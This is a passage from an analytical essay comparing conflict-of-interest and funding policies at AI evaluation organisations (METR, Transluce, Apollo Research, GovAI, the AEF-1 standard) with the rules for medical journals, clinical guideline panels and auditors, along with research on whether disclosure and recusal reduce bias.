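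By contrast, Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI models and builds tools for doing so, may take money from developers and their employees under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, and it publishes what proportion of its revenue they provide. In 2025 it received 32 per cent of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. It had received nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations.

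Publishing those figures is better than what GovAI and METR do, as neither gives amounts for each large donor. But the figures are uncomfortable, because Transluce would lose almost a third of its income if its donors at Anthropic stopped giving. Employees who care about safety might welcome a harsh report on their own company's model, but an evaluator should not have to count on that. The policy also counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave the money, so the 32 per cent would exclude a gift from someone who had left Anthropic a month earlier with a fortune in its shares.

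Apollo Research, a British company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to charge for their work. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that the company generally asks for a fair market price, as firms in established industries do. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result. It takes no separate grants or investments from the organisations it tests, and it recuses staff who have a financial interest in them.

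A fee has a clearer purpose than a donation, but a company that pays for one evaluation can decline to buy the next. METR avoids this problem with money but not with the free tokens it receives. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but credits from a provider as only partly so, because the provider can usually take them back.

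They then examined 12 African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed their own tests but depended on others for computing, data or access were at most partially independent. This follows partly from the study's definitions, which make control of resources a condition of independence. But in practice, depending on others for resources limits evaluators' independence in Berkeley too. Transluce's policy requires it to mention free credits in each piece of research that uses them, which is stricter than a general acknowledgement.

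### The "reasonable person" test

For other conflicts, METR's policy has staff record the full details and what the conflicted person contributed to the risk assessment. Staff then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR reading this record would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. This test can catch ties that nobody thought to list, such as a brother's job or an old friendship. GovAI's policy instead depends on what GovAI itself considers a strong conflict.

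In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the computational social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman quotes METR's test and applies it to the whole field, in which wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely between all of them. He points out that one METR board member used to advise Transluce, and that the head of another evaluator, Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI, Georgetown's CSET and Longview Philanthropy. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the charity were called "Carboniferous Giving".

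The comparison with an oil company's charity fairly describes how the funding looks to an outsider. It is less helpful for judging whether the assessments are biased, because such a charity would be unlikely to fund people who want drilling to stop, while some Anthropic investors do fund people who want AI development to stop. Bak-Coleman answers that independence depends partly on what the public can reasonably believe, whatever the individuals intend. He is right that METR's test does not address his concern, because it covers the staff who work on a particular assessment and METR could apply it perfectly without ever considering its donors.

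METR's staff also have to guess what a reasonable outsider would think, which is hard for people whose friends mostly work in the same field. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be a sensible use of a small part of its new funding. It would be cheaper to show the written details to a few people with no connection to AI safety and publish their answers.

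### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and METR says on its *Careers* page that it contributed to the standard. So two of the organisations that AEF-1 covers helped to write it. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, the standard also sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's access to the model, time, computing resources, and freedom to choose methods and present results.

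Three clauses deal with conflicts of interest. Clause 2.2 bars the company under test from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Clause 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Clause 2.4 requires them to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and a checklist breaks this requirement into specific questions.

After Bak-Coleman's first article, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1, but it did not reassure him. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he complains that the standard takes about 19 pages to do what medical journal editors do in one, and that its 39 references are almost all about AI, with none from the large literature on conflicts of interest. His more serious objections are about what the clauses leave out.

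**Recent and future jobs.** The checklist includes a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last week, or who has an offer to start next week, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, and that the answer on the checklist was still "No". He also names Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report assessing OpenAI.

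This is his best objection. Supporters of AEF-1 could reply that job talks are plainly a potential conflict, so clause 2.4 already covers them. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is METR's own disclosures, so METR apparently told readers more than the question required. But a checklist is meant to keep disclosure from depending on one organisation's good judgement. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant, and AEF-1 could easily add a similar period and a question about pending offers.

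**Competitors' stakes.** Clause 2.2 applies only to the company under test. As worded, it means Anthropic could control an evaluator that tests OpenAI's models, although the evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's shareholding. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. He acknowledges that no public information shows whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

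The bias could run against the company being tested, since a harsh report on OpenAI might help Anthropic. The AI Evaluator Forum's more recent position is stricter than its standard, AEF-1. The signatories of its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) ask that no frontier company own or govern an embedded evaluator. That would rule out control by a competitor, though probably not a small investment like Anthropic's. Adding this condition to AEF-1 would close most of the gap.

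The standard covers direct shareholdings of a spouse, partner or dependant. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, and starts an evaluator with money from their father's charity. The father is also an investor in the company. No question on the checklist would reveal the sister's shares or the father's.

Friendship is much harder to write into a rule, particularly in a field where so many people have worked or lived together. A standard could still list a few relationships that anyone can check, such as siblings, housemates and former partners. Such a list would have covered Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano when they shared a house.

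Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the pressure on evaluators who hope to be invited back. Adan and colleagues describe the same pressure, citing the AI researcher Meredith Whittaker, who argued in 2021 that people who depend on industry's computing have reason to avoid findings that might cost them access later. METR has admitted making concessions to keep companies' cooperation. Disclosure can alert readers to this pressure but does not reduce it. The Forum's letter requests two protections meant to reduce it, one against retaliatory lawsuits and one that would continue funding after an unflattering report. A company could grant both and still decline to renew the arrangement.

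**Donors' holdings.** An evaluator can satisfy AEF-1 without disclosing that its donors own shares in the company it is testing. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, but he doesn't think this settles the matter. His objection is sound, though a full remedy would be impractical because a charity cannot trace every donor's pension fund. It could instead ask anyone who supplies more than, say, a tenth of its budget to disclose any large direct holdings in AI companies, and publish the answers.

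Under the Forum's letter, embedded evaluators should also have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies. Accenture would struggle to meet this condition because it sells services built around Claude. The Forum published the letter on 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. Its signatories, who signed in a personal capacity, include the director of SaferAI, a member of METR's policy staff and GovAI's Markus Anderljung. Their support for the condition counts against the idea that safety groups approve whatever Anthropic does, although none of them risked much by setting out a general principle.

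### Journals, guideline panels and auditors

Medical journals mostly rely on disclosure. An author with industry funding can publish, and readers see a statement of who paid. Disclosure is reasonable when other researchers can repeat the study, but it works less well for an assessment based on a company's confidential documents, since nobody else can check it. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR reported that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence Anthropic had withheld from the public. Readers of such a report depend unusually heavily on the assessors' judgement.

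Panels that write clinical guidelines have stricter rules because doctors act on their recommendations. Under the rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which Bak-Coleman quotes, a tie to a company counts as a conflict if the company makes a product that competes with one the guideline discusses. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on recommendations the tie affects. This lets the panel use the member's knowledge, but the member's arguments can still influence those who vote.

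Auditors of American public companies face outright bans. Nobody on the audit team may own shares in the client, and neither may their spouse. An accountant considering a job with a client must come off the audit until they have turned the job down. Someone who used to work for the client cannot help audit any period when they worked there. The evaluator who was talking to Anthropic about a job would have had to leave the team under rules like these.

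*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows from auditing more cautiously, suggesting that contracts could require evaluators to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, as auditing firms must. Disclosure is the easiest part of the auditors' system to copy, but probably not the most effective.

The American auditing profession largely regulated itself until the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which writes standards, inspects firms, and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. AI evaluators still write their own standards and check their own compliance.

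There is a good argument against copying the auditors' rules in full yet. Accountancy has hundreds of thousands of qualified people, so a firm can quickly replace one who has a conflict. The pool of AI evaluators is much smaller, and a four-year look-back period might exclude many of the people who best understand how developers work. Bans on shares, however, would exclude very few experts, because owners can sell their shares. Ian Hogarth sold his, and his successors in government can do the same.

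### One researcher under each set of rules

Suppose a researcher left a developer six months ago and still owns vested shares in it worth $2 million. Their partner works there. The researcher is now writing advice for legislators on a safety bill that the developer supports.

| Rules | Likely result |
|---|---|
| GovAI | A strong conflict by any ordinary reading, so no part in decisions about the advice and no input to them |
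| University of Cambridge | A declaration to the head of department, who could allow the work to continue |
| METR | Failure of the "reasonable person" test, if METR applied it to policy advice |
| AEF-1 | No application to a bill; in a model evaluation, "No" on current employment and disclosure of the shares |
| Transluce | Recusal from evaluating the developer's models, but no rule about advice on bills |
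| Apollo Research | Recusal from evaluating the developer's models, but no rule about advice on bills |
| *PNAS* | Publication with a declaration, since six months is well within 48 |
| Heart guideline panels | Discussion allowed, but no vote on the recommendations affected |
| American auditors | Removal from the work while either partner owns shares |

Coefficient would instead have to decide whether this person could recommend a grant to a group promoting the bill. If it followed its 2017 practice, it might describe the relationship publicly and make the grant anyway.

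The financial stake is large for one person. If the bill moved the developer's share price by 1 per cent, the researcher would gain or lose $20,000. That roughly equals the largest expected loss in the earlier example of a whole think tank whose funder held Anthropic shares. Yet the written rules focus far more on organisations' funding than on what their policy staff own.

METR, Transluce, Apollo and the AI Evaluator Forum wrote their rules for people who test models. Most of these rules don't cover advice on legislation, even though a law affects every developer rather than just the one being tested. GovAI's policy is the only one in the table from a think tank that mainly gives policy advice, and it is the least specific about shares, spouses and former jobs.

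The researcher could remove the largest conflict by selling the shares. Their partner's job and their six-month-old loyalties would remain, so a colleague should decide what to recommend. The researcher could still answer factual questions in writing, such as how long a certain test takes or which logs a company keeps. If the think tank published those answers with the advice, legislators would benefit from the inside knowledge and could see where it came from.

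### Whether disclosure and recusal reduce bias

Most of the research on disclosure comes from psychology and medicine. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, some participants guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some of the advisers earned more if the guess was high. When these advisers knew that their incentive had been disclosed, they exaggerated more. The guessers allowed for this, but not enough, and guessed worse than people who hadn't been told about the incentive.

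One explanation is that advisers feel freer to push their own interests once they have disclosed a conflict of interest. Another is that they exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice. Either could apply to a think tank that lists its donors in a report but sets no other limits on what it writes.

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In experiments that Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain published in 2013, people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private. An official who reads a disclosure alone is therefore likely to feel less pressure than one who hears it from the expert in person.

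Readers may ignore disclosures. In 2019, Leslie John and colleagues published a randomised trial in which some peer reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* received authors' conflict declarations and others did not. The two groups gave the manuscripts similar ratings on average. Legislators' staff are unlikely to do better than trained reviewers whose job was to look for weaknesses.

Disclosure does seem to help when people can still avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who faced a disclosure requirement often avoided conflicts so that they would have nothing to disclose. On this evidence, AEF-1's checklist would help most before an evaluation starts, while an evaluator can still sell shares or put off a job interview. The answers may have little effect by the time the report is published.

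There is less evidence on recusal, and most of it comes from the committees of outside experts that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new medicines. In 2006 Peter Lurie and colleagues recalculated the committees' votes without the members who had declared conflicts. In most meetings the margin became less favourable to the drug, but the outcome never changed. Genevieve Pham-Kanter later studied the votes of nearly 1,400 members and found that those with ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to support it, while those who also had ties to its competitors were not.

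Pham-Kanter's result complicates Bak-Coleman's objection about competitors, since an evaluator linked to several developers may be less biased than one linked to a single developer. It also suggests that METR's practice of taking free tokens from many developers is safer than depending on one.

Neither study could measure what conflicted members said before the vote. If they persuaded others, recounting without their votes would understate their influence, and a rule that lets them speak but not vote would leave most of that influence in place. GovAI's requirement that conflicted people stay silent addresses this directly, but a small organisation that enforced it strictly might often lose the advice of the only person who knew the answer.
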